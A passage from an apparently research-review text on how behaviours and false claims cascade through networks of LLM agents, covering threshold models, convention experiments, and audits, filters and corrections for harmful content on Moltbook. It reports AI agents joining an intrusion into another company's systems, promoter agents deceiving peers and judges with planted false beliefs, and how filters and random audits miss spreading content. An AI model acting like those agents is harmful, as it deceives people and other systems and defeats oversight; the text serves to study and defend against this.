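where *p*ₖ is the share of agents with *k* contacts, *v*ₖ is the share of those agents that are vulnerable, and *z* is the average number of contacts. In words, follow a random link from a new adopter to the agent at the other end. If that agent is vulnerable, count its other contacts, and if not, count zero. The average count must be above 1. It plays the same role as R in a branching process.

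For example, suppose half the agents have two contacts and half have four. A link is twice as likely to lead to an agent with four contacts. With a threshold of 30%, only the agents with two contacts are vulnerable, and each has one other contact, so the average is 1/3 × 1 = 0.33 and cascades stay small. With a threshold of 25%, the agents with four contacts are vulnerable too. They add 2/3 × 3 = 2, which brings the average to 2.33, and a single seed can start a cascade through the whole network.

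Cascades can therefore fail because a network has too few links or too many. At the sparse limit, Watts found that cascade sizes follow a power law with exponent 3/2, as in critical branching. Near the dense limit, almost every cascade is tiny, but a very rare one reaches nearly everyone. This happened once in 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 agents with about six contacts each, and nobody could have predicted it from the seed.

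### Measuring one agent in every position

Watts had to assume the thresholds, but Baumann and Starnini measured them for Mistral 7B, a small open model. They compared the resulting predictions with cascades among 1,000 agents running on that model, using three kinds of network. Two were random, one averaging two contacts per agent and the other five. The third averaged about six, but most agents had three to five contacts while a few hubs had many more, up to 155.

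The prompt described the agent as a social media user trying to maximize engagement. The agent saw a political post and the number of accounts it followed that supported the post, then answered yes or no to resharing it. Baumann and Starnini define *f*(*m*, *k*) as the probability of a yes when *m* of an agent's *k* contacts have shared. With 200 answers for each combination of *m* and *k*, covering 147 values of *k* took about two million queries per post.

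The same fraction of contacts sharing a post had very different effects depending on how many contacts the agent had. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared, the agent shared at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had shared, it shared 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. With 20 contacts, the agent's probability of sharing passed one half when about six of them (28% to 34%) had shared. With 152 contacts, it passed one half when 12 to 18 (8% to 12%) had shared, so the threshold was neither a fixed fraction nor a fixed number of contacts.

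Baumann and Starnini say this agrees with De Marzo and colleagues' finding that majorities exert a weaker force in larger groups. Both results show that group size matters, but the effects differ. A weaker majority force flattens the response curve and leaves its midpoint at 50%, whereas here the midpoint moves.

The content of the post mattered most when an agent had few contacts. With one sharer among three contacts, the agent shared "Everybody should have the right to own a gun" 82% of the time, but shared each of the other three posts no more than 23% of the time. With many contacts, the four posts had similar curves. Nobody has checked whether the gun post would still stand out if it were worded differently.

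### From one decision to a final size

Because an agent that declines gets another chance each time one more contact shares, the probability that it has shared by the time *m* contacts have is

F(*m*, *k*) = 1 − (1 − *f*(1, *k*)) (1 − *f*(2, *k*)) … (1 − *f*(*m*, *k*))

This is the earlier formula for cumulative adoption, with sharing contacts in place of exposures. In an invented example, every agent has four contacts and shares with probability 5% after the first of them shares, 90% after the second and 100% after the third. Then F is 0.05 after one, 1 − 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.905 after two, and 1 after three. Such an agent is equivalent to one that draws a random threshold at the start and keeps it, so the order in which its contacts share doesn't matter.

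The next step is *mean-field theory*, which replaces the particular contacts of each agent with average ones. Let *s* be the share of agents that are seeds and *q* the probability that a contact has shared. Baumann and Starnini use an equation from Gleeson and Cahalane:

*q* = *s* + (1 − *s*) Σ (*k* *p*ₖ/*z*) Σ C(*k* − 1, *m*) *q*^*m* (1 − *q*)^(*k* − 1 − *m*) F(*m*, *k*)

The first sum runs over the number of contacts *k*, weighted by how often a link leads to an agent with *k* contacts. The second runs over how many of that agent's other *k* − 1 contacts have shared. Because each agent's decision depends on its contacts' decisions, *q* appears on both sides of the equation, which is solved by repeated substitution.

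The example starts with 10% seeds and *q* = 0.10. The probability that exactly one of an agent's three other contacts has shared is 0.243. For exactly two it is 0.027, and for all three it is 0.001. The probability that a non-seed agent has shared is therefore 0.243 × 0.05 + 0.027 × 0.905 + 0.001 = 0.038, and the new *q* is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.038 = 0.134. Repeating the calculation with *q* = 0.134 gives 0.154, and the values settle at 0.219. The same calculation with all four contacts instead of three then gives the final size.

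| Seeds | Final share of agents |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8% |
| 10% | 29% |
| 11% | 100% |

With 11% seeds, the repeated substitution settles only at *q* = 1. The tipping point is at about 10.3%, where the lower solution disappears. Watts's condition would not have revealed this tipping point. One sharing contact triggers only 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 further adoptions on average, far below 1, so a tiny seed does not start a large cascade. A seed above the tipping point does because many agents then have two sharing contacts.

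The theory assumes that an agent's contacts are rarely connected to each other. *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (Hackett, Melnik and Gleeson, 2010) extended it to one class of clustered networks, where such connections are common. This matters because clustering helped borderline claims spread among Banerjee and Moghaddas's agents.

### How good were the predictions?

The table gives the predicted tipping points, meaning the share of seeds at which the final cascade first includes half of the agents.

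| Post | Two contacts on average | Five contacts on average | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited." | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| "Migration must be stopped." | none up to 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

Cascades of live agents followed these predictions closely. The gun post differed from the other posts on the sparsest network, where it spread from a seed of 1.6% to about 73% of the agents. Watts's number for the gun post on that network is 0.79, close to the critical value of 1, compared with 0.03 to 0.33 for the other posts.

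For three of the four posts, cascades started most easily in the network with hubs. In Watts's model, by contrast, random seeds are less likely to start cascades in very unequal networks than in equal ones, because the vulnerable agents have few contacts. This difference is likely partly because Watts gave hubs the same threshold fraction as everyone else, while Mistral's hubs needed a much smaller one. The seeds were also much larger than the tiny ones in Watts's condition.

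Live agents spread the police post, and to a lesser extent the milder migration post, slightly more easily than predicted. The prediction should have matched almost exactly, since the simulation used the same prompts that had been measured. Sampling error is a possible cause. An estimate of *f* from 200 answers can easily be off by a few percentage points, and cascades magnify such errors near a tipping point. In the invented example, a small error in the response changes *q* by about 1.8 times the error with 5% seeds, but by nearly nine times the error with 10%.

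### The cost of ignoring degree

Measuring one response curve and using it for every agent would take much less work. Baumann and Starnini tested this by averaging their curves over all the degrees in a network, so that an agent's response depended only on the fraction of its contacts that had shared the post. On the network with hubs, the predicted final size was off by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points, depending on the post. The averaged curve predicted that a seed of 1% or less would set off a cascade through the whole network, but the real tipping points were between 4% and 13%.

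These errors are partly due to an odd choice of average, which gave each degree equal weight however few agents had it. Agents with ten or more contacts made up 11% of the network but received 94% of the weight, so the average agent behaved like a hub. When Baumann and Starnini weighted each degree by its number of agents, the errors on the same network fell to between 8 and 15 points. Weighting by how often a cascade reaches agents of each degree gave errors of 4 to 15 points. Ignoring degree still causes substantial errors, but a careful researcher's would be smaller than the headline range suggests.

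Measuring the response in one large group worked even worse. When agents with few contacts followed the curve measured with 155 contacts and responded to the fraction who had shared, everything spread from the smallest seed. When they responded to the number who had shared, almost nothing spread, because an agent with four contacts can never see fifteen of them share.

The error also has no simple correction, because it differed between posts by a factor of about two even when the network and the overall dependence on degree were the same. Its size depends on whether the average curve is wrong at the degrees and exposure counts that a cascade passes through. On the sparsest network, averaging even underestimated the gun post's spread, by up to 50 points, because it hid how readily agents with few contacts shared after a single exposure.

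### Why it works, and what real agents would add

Baumann and Starnini point out that their success is expected. Each agent made a yes-or-no decision, remembered nothing, never took back a share, and saw only the post and two numbers. If *f* records the response to every combination of those numbers, it describes the agent completely. The experiment confirms that the theory works for such agents and shows that degree can't be left out, but it doesn't show that cascades on a site like Moltbook would be as predictable.

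If an agent remembers declining a post, its second decision depends on its first, and the product formula for F no longer holds. The effect of memory can also depend on the network. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) had 16 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash try to agree on one of ten letters, with each agent remembering its last two, five or ten interactions. With longer memory, agents settled more slowly in networks with short paths between them. In more centralized or clustered networks they settled faster, but into groups that used different letters.

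Cascades are also harder to predict when the agents run on different models. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues tested seven open models on three tasks, such as detecting sarcasm, in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026). One model gave an answer, read a dissenting answer and explanation from another, and then answered again. The shift depended more on the receiving model than on the sender. Gemma 27B was the most easily swayed, although in the sarcasm task it had given the same answer all ten times for 99.95% of the texts. In 7% to 15% of exchanges, depending on the task, the dissent made the model more committed to its original answer.

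One response curve for each receiving model might therefore be a reasonable start, but a prediction also has to account for which model sends the message. GPT-OSS 20B was 17% to 79% less susceptible to other models than to a copy of itself, while Llama 70B was 13% to 27% more susceptible to others.

Agents' feeds also change as they gain and lose contacts, so a prediction may require degrees that nobody has measured. Real feeds rarely show how many contacts have shared a post, so a researcher would have to measure how agents respond to whole feeds instead of to two numbers.

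Agents with more complex behavior can also be predictable. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran about 10,000 groups, typically of 32 agents, that argued over mathematics problems or political statements for eight rounds. The agents had different expertise or personalities, gave reasons in their messages, and could change their minds and change them back. A model borrowed from the physics of magnets predicted their opinions better than standard alternatives, even on types of network it had not been fitted to. However, El and colleagues fitted it to opinion changes in groups that had already interacted, whereas Baumann and Starnini's method of measuring agents one at a time needs no group.

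### Conventions in populations of 100,000

Agents in Baumann and Starnini's simulation could not unshare a post, so sharing could only spread. A convention, such as which of two words to use, can be reversed at any time, and it is useful only if others follow it too. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, studied conventions in populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Pairs of linked agents meet at random, and each agent says one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. No agent is told to seek agreement across the population.

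Passaro and colleagues used lookup tables from *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) because running that many live models would be far too expensive. Each table gives a model's probability of choosing either word for every possible memory of its last five meetings. There are 1,365 such memories, including the shorter ones from the start of the game. Flint and colleagues found that simulations using these tables closely matched live models. The tables account for memory, but they grow quickly as memory gets longer, and a memory of ten meetings would require about 1.4 million entries.

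The tables came from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, and covered eleven pairs of words, such as "she" and "he". Passaro and colleagues compared a population where any two agents could meet with three sparser networks: one with large hubs, one where agents had nearly equal numbers of contacts, and one where every agent had four contacts.

For three of the four models, consensus took longest when every agent had four contacts, up to 12 times as long as in the fully mixed population. Neighbours that keep meeting soon agree with one another, and these local agreements then persist despite influence from the rest of the network. To test this, Passaro and colleagues reshuffled everyone's contacts before each meeting, keeping the number of contacts the same. Agents then reached consensus 14% faster in the typical case and 45% faster in the ten slowest cases. For Llama, the fourth model,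 there was no consistent link between the network and the speed of consensus.

Local agreement can also help a whole population agree. Llama populations choosing between "young" and "old" never reached consensus when any agent could interact with any other, at any size from 1,000 up. They always did when each agent had four contacts, and also on the network where agents had nearly equal numbers of contacts. With reshuffled contacts, they again failed to do so. Passaro and colleagues conclude that the effect requires lasting ties between neighbours. A plausible explanation is that a few regular partners behave like a small population, and small populations do reach consensus on this pair. The effect is unusual, however, since populations choosing between "more" and "less" stayed mixed on nearly every network at these sizes.

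The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, the same word won most runs on every network. In one exception, GPT-4o populations nearly always settled on "she" when any agent could interact with any other, but usually on "he" when each agent had four contacts.

### Overturning a convention

Passaro and colleagues then started with 10,000 agents that all used one word and replaced some of them with *committed* agents, which always said the other word. They looked for the smallest committed minority that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs. Overturning a convention is harder than spreading a post to agents with no existing habit, because agents that switch keep meeting others that still use the old word, and may switch back. The results are therefore not comparable with the tipping points for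 posts.

On the network with large hubs, the median minority was about 3% of agents when its members held the best-connected positions, 16% at random positions and 35% at the least-connected ones. Hubs have more influence because the software picks links at random, so agents with more links take part in more meetings. In any single meeting, a hub is no more persuasive than another agent, since agents don't know how many contacts their partner has.

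The number of meetings explains almost all of the difference. The table pairs each published minority with the share of all link ends its agents would hold, calculated from the networks' degree distributions.

| Position of committed agents | Large hubs: share of agents | Share of link ends | Nearly equal degrees: share of agents | Share of link ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best connected | 2.6% | 16% | 6.4% | 13% |
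| Random | 16.0% | 16% | 12.8% | 13% |
| Least connected | 34.9% | 17% | 15.4% | 13% |

On each network, the share of links that committed agents needed to overturn a convention was typically about the same wherever they were placed. These shares are medians over many models and words, so they may match less closely in individual cases. If the software picked random agents instead of random links, hubs would take part in fewer meetings and probably have a smaller advantage.

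The medians also combine very different results for different models and words. On the network with large hubs, with committed agents placed at random, the median minority needed to overturn a Llama convention was 26% when the convention was the word the population naturally prefers, but only 0.1% when it was the other word. A few of Llama's conventions collapsed without any committed agents. By contrast, three of QwQ's conventions survived until at least 95% of the agents were committed to the alternative, even when the committed agents held the hubs.

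Conventions were usually harder to overturn in fully mixed populations, where any agent could meet any other, than in sparse ones. For GPT-4o and Phi-4, the minority needed was largest in the fully mixed population and smallest when each agent had four contacts. A test on a fully mixed group could therefore make these models' conventions look more stable than they would be on a real network. The order was reversed for Llama's preferred words, where the median minority needed was 24% in the fully mixed population and 31% when each agent had four contacts.

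## What do these patterns imply for false claims and unsafe instructions?

In experiments, a single AI agent can often convince most of a small group of a false claim. There is much less evidence about unsafe instructions, because public records show which instructions agents post but not whether other agents carry them out. In both cases, the size of cascades and how agents' responses change with repeated exposure affect how an operator should look for harmful content and what it would take to stop it.

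### Risky instructions on Moltbook

Manik and Wang (2026) measured how often agents on Moltbook tell one another what to do in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*. They searched 39,026 posts for cues such as "run", "execute", "must" and "how to", and found at least one in 18.4% of them. They also sorted 5,712 comments by keyword. Most were neutral, and agreement was more common than caution. But cautionary replies, such as "unsafe" or "don't do this", made up a larger share of replies to posts with these cues than to other posts.

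Manik and Wang see this as a sign that agents challenge risky instructions without any human oversight. The keywords are too crude to establish that. Matching on them counts "You should read this poem" as an instruction and misses harmful requests that avoid the listed words. A post about computer security is also likely to contain "run" and get replies containing "risky", even if everyone agrees with it. So 18.4% of posts contain directive wording, but the share with unsafe instructions could be far smaller.

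Agents can join one another in harmful action. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined an intrusion into another company's systems, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

### False claims in small groups

In *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024), five agents talked in a group chat for three rounds. One agent had a false belief, such as the wrong sport for a professional athlete. None of the others gave the false answer when asked alone, but after the chat they gave it 22% to 51% of the time, depending on the model and the set of facts. For claims written to be toxic, the rate was 10% to 18%. In a test with one of the models, the rate fell from 42% with five agents to 29% with ten.

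After the conversation ended, agents also repeated ordinary false facts 19% to 51% of the time when they answered questions using stored chats.

Those models were small and are now old. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, some much newer, on 540 invented claims. Each group had six agents, one of which promoted the claim. Over ten rounds, the agents exchanged messages, kept private notes and searched a simulated web. The promoter published a supporting article every round, and so did any other agent that accepted the claim. The table gives results for five models, averaged over three communication networks.

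| Model | Accepted the claim when asked alone | Accepted it after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |

For most models, the final share depended little on which agents could message one another. It also stayed high when the other agents never published anything. Much of the spread therefore probably came directly from the promoter's articles, which every agent could find, rather than from agents passing the message to one another.

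The agents also had little to weigh against those articles, because every claim was about something invented that none of the background pages mentioned. It is an understandable mistake to believe in a new product after reading several articles about it. But agents running on Qwen models also accepted claims that Yu and colleagues classed as impossible, at an average rate of 82%.

A false claim can spread even if no agent is trying to deceive the others. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage to one, two or all three members of a group and had them debate a question. When only one agent received the passage, debate did no better than a majority vote among three agents that never spoke to one another. The group appeared resistant because the two agents without the passage outnumbered the third.

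Agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent were also no more likely to switch to its answer than to any other dissenter's. It had more influence mainly because it disagreed more often and because it sometimes spoke last. Other agents adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first.

False beliefs can also pass to agents further down a chain. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, 2026) reports that when false beliefs were planted in one set of agents, the agents judging their work were deceived more than 60% of the time.

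### What a random audit misses

Suppose an operator wants to know how far harmful claims spread and examines 100 cascades at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the largest 1% is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. The operator would need to examine 299 cascades to reduce that chance to 5%.

An audit that misses the largest cascades will underestimate the mean cascade size. With Yee and Koh's exponent of 2.57, the top 1% of cascades hold about 19% of adoptions, so an audit that misses that entire 1% will typically underestimate the mean by about 18%. With an exponent of 2.22, the shortfall is about 43%.

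Some audits will instead overestimate the average cascade size. Yee and Sharma's largest cascade had 48,858 agents, while the mean was 322.5. A random sample of 100 cascades has about a 1% chance of including the largest one, which would add 489 to the sample's average by itself. Overestimates and underestimates would cancel over many audits, but an operator who runs only one will probably get a figure that is too low.

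Sampling adoptions is much better than sampling cascades. The operator picks a random adoption and examines the cascade it belongs to, so a cascade of 10,000 agents is a hundred times as likely to come up as one of 100. If the largest 1% of cascades contain 19% of adoptions, the chance that 100 picks miss all of those cascades is less than one in a billion.

Yee and Koh reasonably warn that harmful content may spread widely before anyone detects it. They also warn that rare, very large events can dominate what agents are exposed to, but this is a stronger claim than their own exponent supports, since it implies that about 81% of adoptions fall outside the top 1%.

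A cascade's size is also only a rough guide to harm. Ten agents with access to their owners' bank accounts could do more damage by carrying out an instruction than 20,000 agents could by repeating a slogan. Any audit of large cascades therefore needs a separate check on agents with powerful permissions, even those that influence few others.

### How many transmissions must a filter block?

Under simple contagion, blocking a share *b* of transmissions at random reduces the reproduction number from R to R(1 − *b*). Cascades stay small if this is below 1, which requires

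*b* > 1 − 1/R

| R | Share of transmissions to block |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | more than 9% |
| 1.5 | more than 33% |
| 2 | more than 50% |
| 4 | more than 75% |

Large cascades can still occur when R is just below 1. If R starts at 1.5, blocking 40% of transmissions lowers it to 0.9, and about one cascade in sixty reaches 100 agents. Blocking half lowers R to 0.75 and the mean cascade size to four agents.

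The formula assumes that every transmission is equally likely to be blocked. A real filter may catch every copy of a claim in one wording and none in another. Even if it blocks half of all copies on the first day, the wording it misses keeps spreading at R = 1.5 and soon makes up nearly all the remaining copies.

The formula is also less useful if a cascade is mainly a broadcast. Suppose 500 agents adopt a harmful tip directly from one prominent post, and each adoption causes 0.15 more on average. The total is 500/(1 − 0.15), or about 588. Blocking everything those 500 agents pass on would prevent only about 88 adoptions, while halving the post's audience would prevent about 294. Moltbook's discussions are flat, which suggests that limiting a post's audience would often be more effective there.

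Blocking affects complex contagion differently because an agent has to receive several messages. If a filter blocks a third of messages at random, an agent that needs two messages receives both 44% of the time, and one that needs three receives all of them 30% of the time.

The effect on a whole network can be even larger. In the earlier invented example of agents with four contacts each, everyone ended up sharing when 11% of agents were seeds. If a filter hides 10% of shares at random, the same calculation shows only about 24% of agents end up sharing. Under simple contagion at R = 1.5, the same filter would lower R to 1.35, and large cascades would still occur.

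But 11% is only just above the tipping point. When 30% of agents are seeds, the final size is still about 98% with the filter. Breaking up reinforcement works well while a claim has few supporters but poorly once it has many.

An operator therefore needs to know which kind of contagion spreads a harmful item. In Banerjee and Moghaddas's study, agents usually accepted a doubtful claim only after hearing it from several peers, but those with a credulous persona needed only one. No comparable response curve exists for unsafe instructions.

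### Are several channels better than one?

Yee and Koh also suggest spreading useful information, such as important updates and norms, through several independent channels instead of one broadcast. They reason that adoption saturates and that familiarity may make agents less likely to adopt something from a source they have already heard.

Their data can't support this. They measure exposure as a running count that rises by one each time an agent sees a phrase, whether from the same author or a new one, and the regressions don't separate the two. If the hazard ratio of 0.528 described a real effect, it would apply to both kinds of exposure, so adding channels would make adoption less likely.

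The archive lists each post's author, so researchers could count distinct authors separately from repeated posts. But many of those authors may belong to one owner, since Wiz reported an average of 88 registered agents per person.

The advice to use several channels could still be right, but Centola's experiment can't show whether it is, because no participant received two invitations from the same buddy. Using several channels would also help a false claim spread if that claim needs reinforcement.

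### Is there no epidemic threshold?

De Marzo and colleagues draw a more alarming conclusion from their eight months of Moltbook data. They argue that engagement on the site is scale-free, meaning it follows a power law, and that there is therefore no epidemic threshold. Misinformation could then persist indefinitely and reach the whole population through hubs, however weakly it spreads.

The argument relies on a theorem from *Epidemic Spreading in Scale-Free Networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001). The paper models an infection that people can recover from and catch again. Let λ be the rate at which an infected person infects each contact, divided by the rate of recovery. The infection persists only if λ is above

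λ_c = ⟨*k*⟩ / ⟨*k*²⟩

where ⟨*k*⟩ is the average number of contacts and ⟨*k*²⟩ is the average of its square. The square appears because hubs matter twice. They are more likely to catch the infection, and they pass it to more people.

If everyone has eight contacts, the threshold is 8/64, or 0.125. If 99% of people have four contacts and 1% have 400, the average is still about eight, but the threshold falls to about 0.005. In an infinite network whose degrees follow a power law with an exponent between 2 and 3, ⟨*k*²⟩ is infinite and the threshold is zero.

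This result is sound, but Moltbook may not meet its conditions. The theorem depends on the distribution of contacts per agent. De Marzo and colleagues report heavy tails in comments per post and in posts and subscribers per submolt, none of which shows who reads whom. The eight-month comment data also favour a lognormal distribution, and a network with lognormal degrees has a finite ⟨*k*²⟩, which puts its threshold above zero.

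Any real network is finite too. With an exponent of 2.5 and a minimum of one contact, the threshold is one over the square root of the largest hub's number of contacts. It is 0.1 if that hub has 100 contacts and 0.01 if it has 10,000. Some items will fall below even a threshold of 0.01.

The theorem also assumes that contact works in both directions. On a social site, an agent with 10,000 readers may read very little, and its context window limits how much it can read at once. If audience size is unrelated to how much an agent reads, hubs are no more likely than anyone else to pick up an item, and the threshold in the example with 400-contact hubs returns to about 0.125.

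Even when the threshold is zero, an item may not reach everyone. In the network that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied in most detail, the infected share at low λ is roughly 2 exp(−1/(*m*λ)), where *m* is half the average number of contacts. With six contacts on average and λ = 0.05, about 0.25% of the population is infected at any time.

Finally, the theorem is about simple contagion. If agents need to hear a claim from two or more sources before passing it on, a claim that starts with very few agents usually dies out, even in a network with hubs. Hubs do help many items spread, just as they helped committed minorities overturn conventions, but whether Moltbook has an epidemic threshold is an open question.

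### Warnings, labels and corrections

Yu and colleagues compared four safeguards under the same conditions, removing the promoter after five rounds in every case. The first two safeguards operated from the start, and the last two began in round six. The figures match those for Qwen3-8B, a small model that accepted most of the claims.

| Safeguard | Agents that accepted the claim at the end | Claims that all five agents accepted |
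|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to think independently | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| Labels on official pages | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| Articles refuting the claim | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Correction sent to every agent | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The general reminder did little, but a more specific one can help. Becker and colleagues told agents in one sentence that the extra information might be unreliable. This warning raised accuracy under majority voting by up to 18 percentage points when all three agents had read a false passage, and didn't significantly lower it when the passage was true. Their questions were about things the models often already knew, so an agent that doubted the passage could use its own knowledge instead. Yu and colleagues' agents couldn't do this because they knew nothing about the invented products.

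*When Agents “Misremember” Collectively* (Xu, 2026) reports that a set of defences reduced shared false memories by an average of 74%. The defences included prompts to scrutinise sources and changes to the models themselves, so the average doesn't show the effect of the prompts alone.

Assigning an agent to check the others has had mixed results. A later version of *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* reports that supervisory agents reduced the spread of false facts. Becker and colleagues' verifier never improved accuracy and sometimes lowered it. The verifier listed unsupported claims just before the vote, after the other agents had stated their answers, and this timing may explain the difference between the two results.

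### Safeguards that act on the spread

**Tracing origin.** *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking where beliefs come from, because agents can mistake repetition for support. Labels alone are a weak defense, as the table shows, perhaps because marking some pages as official doesn't tell an agent that the others are false. Verifying identities doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Simon's *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes a group that acted on a false shared belief even though some of its agents used cryptographic signatures to check whom they were dealing with. Tracing also requires logs of what each agent reads, which owners may not want to share, and paraphrasing can make a claim's source impossible to trace.

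**Counting independent sources.** In the earlier example, an ideal reasoner raised the probability of a claim from 3% to 68% after five independent peers accepted it. If all five got the claim from one agent, the reasoner should raise it only to 7%. A feed that groups copies of a claim by their original source would help agents tell these cases apart. Independence is hard to judge, though, because two agents with different owners may run on the same model and make the same mistake. If the feed also grouped independent reports, it would hide real confirmation.

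**Slowing reposts** gives moderators time, though it doesn't reduce R if every repost eventually appears. At R = 1.5, one seed leads to about 390 adoptions in six hours if generations are half an hour apart, and about 32 if they are an hour apart. The same delay would hold back urgent warnings. Limits can also fail, as Moltbook's limit on comments evidently did in February.

In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), false information spread faster and reached more of the network when it started with central agents, while errors from peripheral agents often stayed contained. True information also spread better from the centre. Extra checks on central agents are therefore efficient, but silencing those agents would remove the best route for corrections. The set of central agents may also change faster than an operator can review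 it.

**Mixing models** could stop some cascades. Suppose that R would be 1.5 if all agents ran on a susceptible model and 0.3 if all ran on a resistant one. In an evenly mixed population, where each agent that adopts the item reaches the same number of others, R would be 0.9, which is below the 1 needed to sustain a cascade. But if agents mostly read others on the same model, the susceptible half can still sustain one. Yu and colleagues found that a promoter running on the small Qwen3-8B could also influence agents on other models, and Becker and colleagues did not test mixed groups. Adding resistant models is also likely to cost more than running every agent on the cheapest model.

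If cascade sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 2.57, cascades that reach a given size grow to about 2.75 times that size on average. Stopping one at 100 agents would prevent about 175 further adoptions on average, compared with about 1,750 for one that has reached 1,000. Acting early means judging many cascades that would have died out anyway, so it will also remove more harmless posts.

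Removing the source isn't enough. When Yu and colleagues removed the promoter after five rounds but left its articles and the agents' notes in place, average acceptance five rounds later had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility. Acceptance had already levelled off before the removal, so the test shows that removal came too late, but removal in the first round might still work. On a real site, a moderator can delete posts but usually can't reach the agents' memory files on their owners' computers.

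### How corrections spread

Many of these safeguards affect corrections and safety norms as well as false claims, because all of them spread by the same routes. A filter that hides a tenth of all shares will also hide some warnings, and a norm that agents adopt only after hearing it from several peers may then not spread at all.

A correction also has to reach agents that keep confirming the false claim to one another. This may be why the correction sent to every agent worked much better than the refuting articles, which agents had to find in their search results. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, since the two messages also differed in how they reached the agents and who they came from. The same channel would also spread a false correction effectively, so it would need stronger protection than an ordinary account.

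Accurate information may have some advantage over false information. In Becker and colleagues' tests of commonsense reasoning, giving one of the three agents a true passage produced 48% to 81% of the improvement from giving it to all three. Giving one agent a false passage caused only 25% to 28% of the loss from giving it to all three. The gap was smaller for factual questions, and one of the three models showed no gap.
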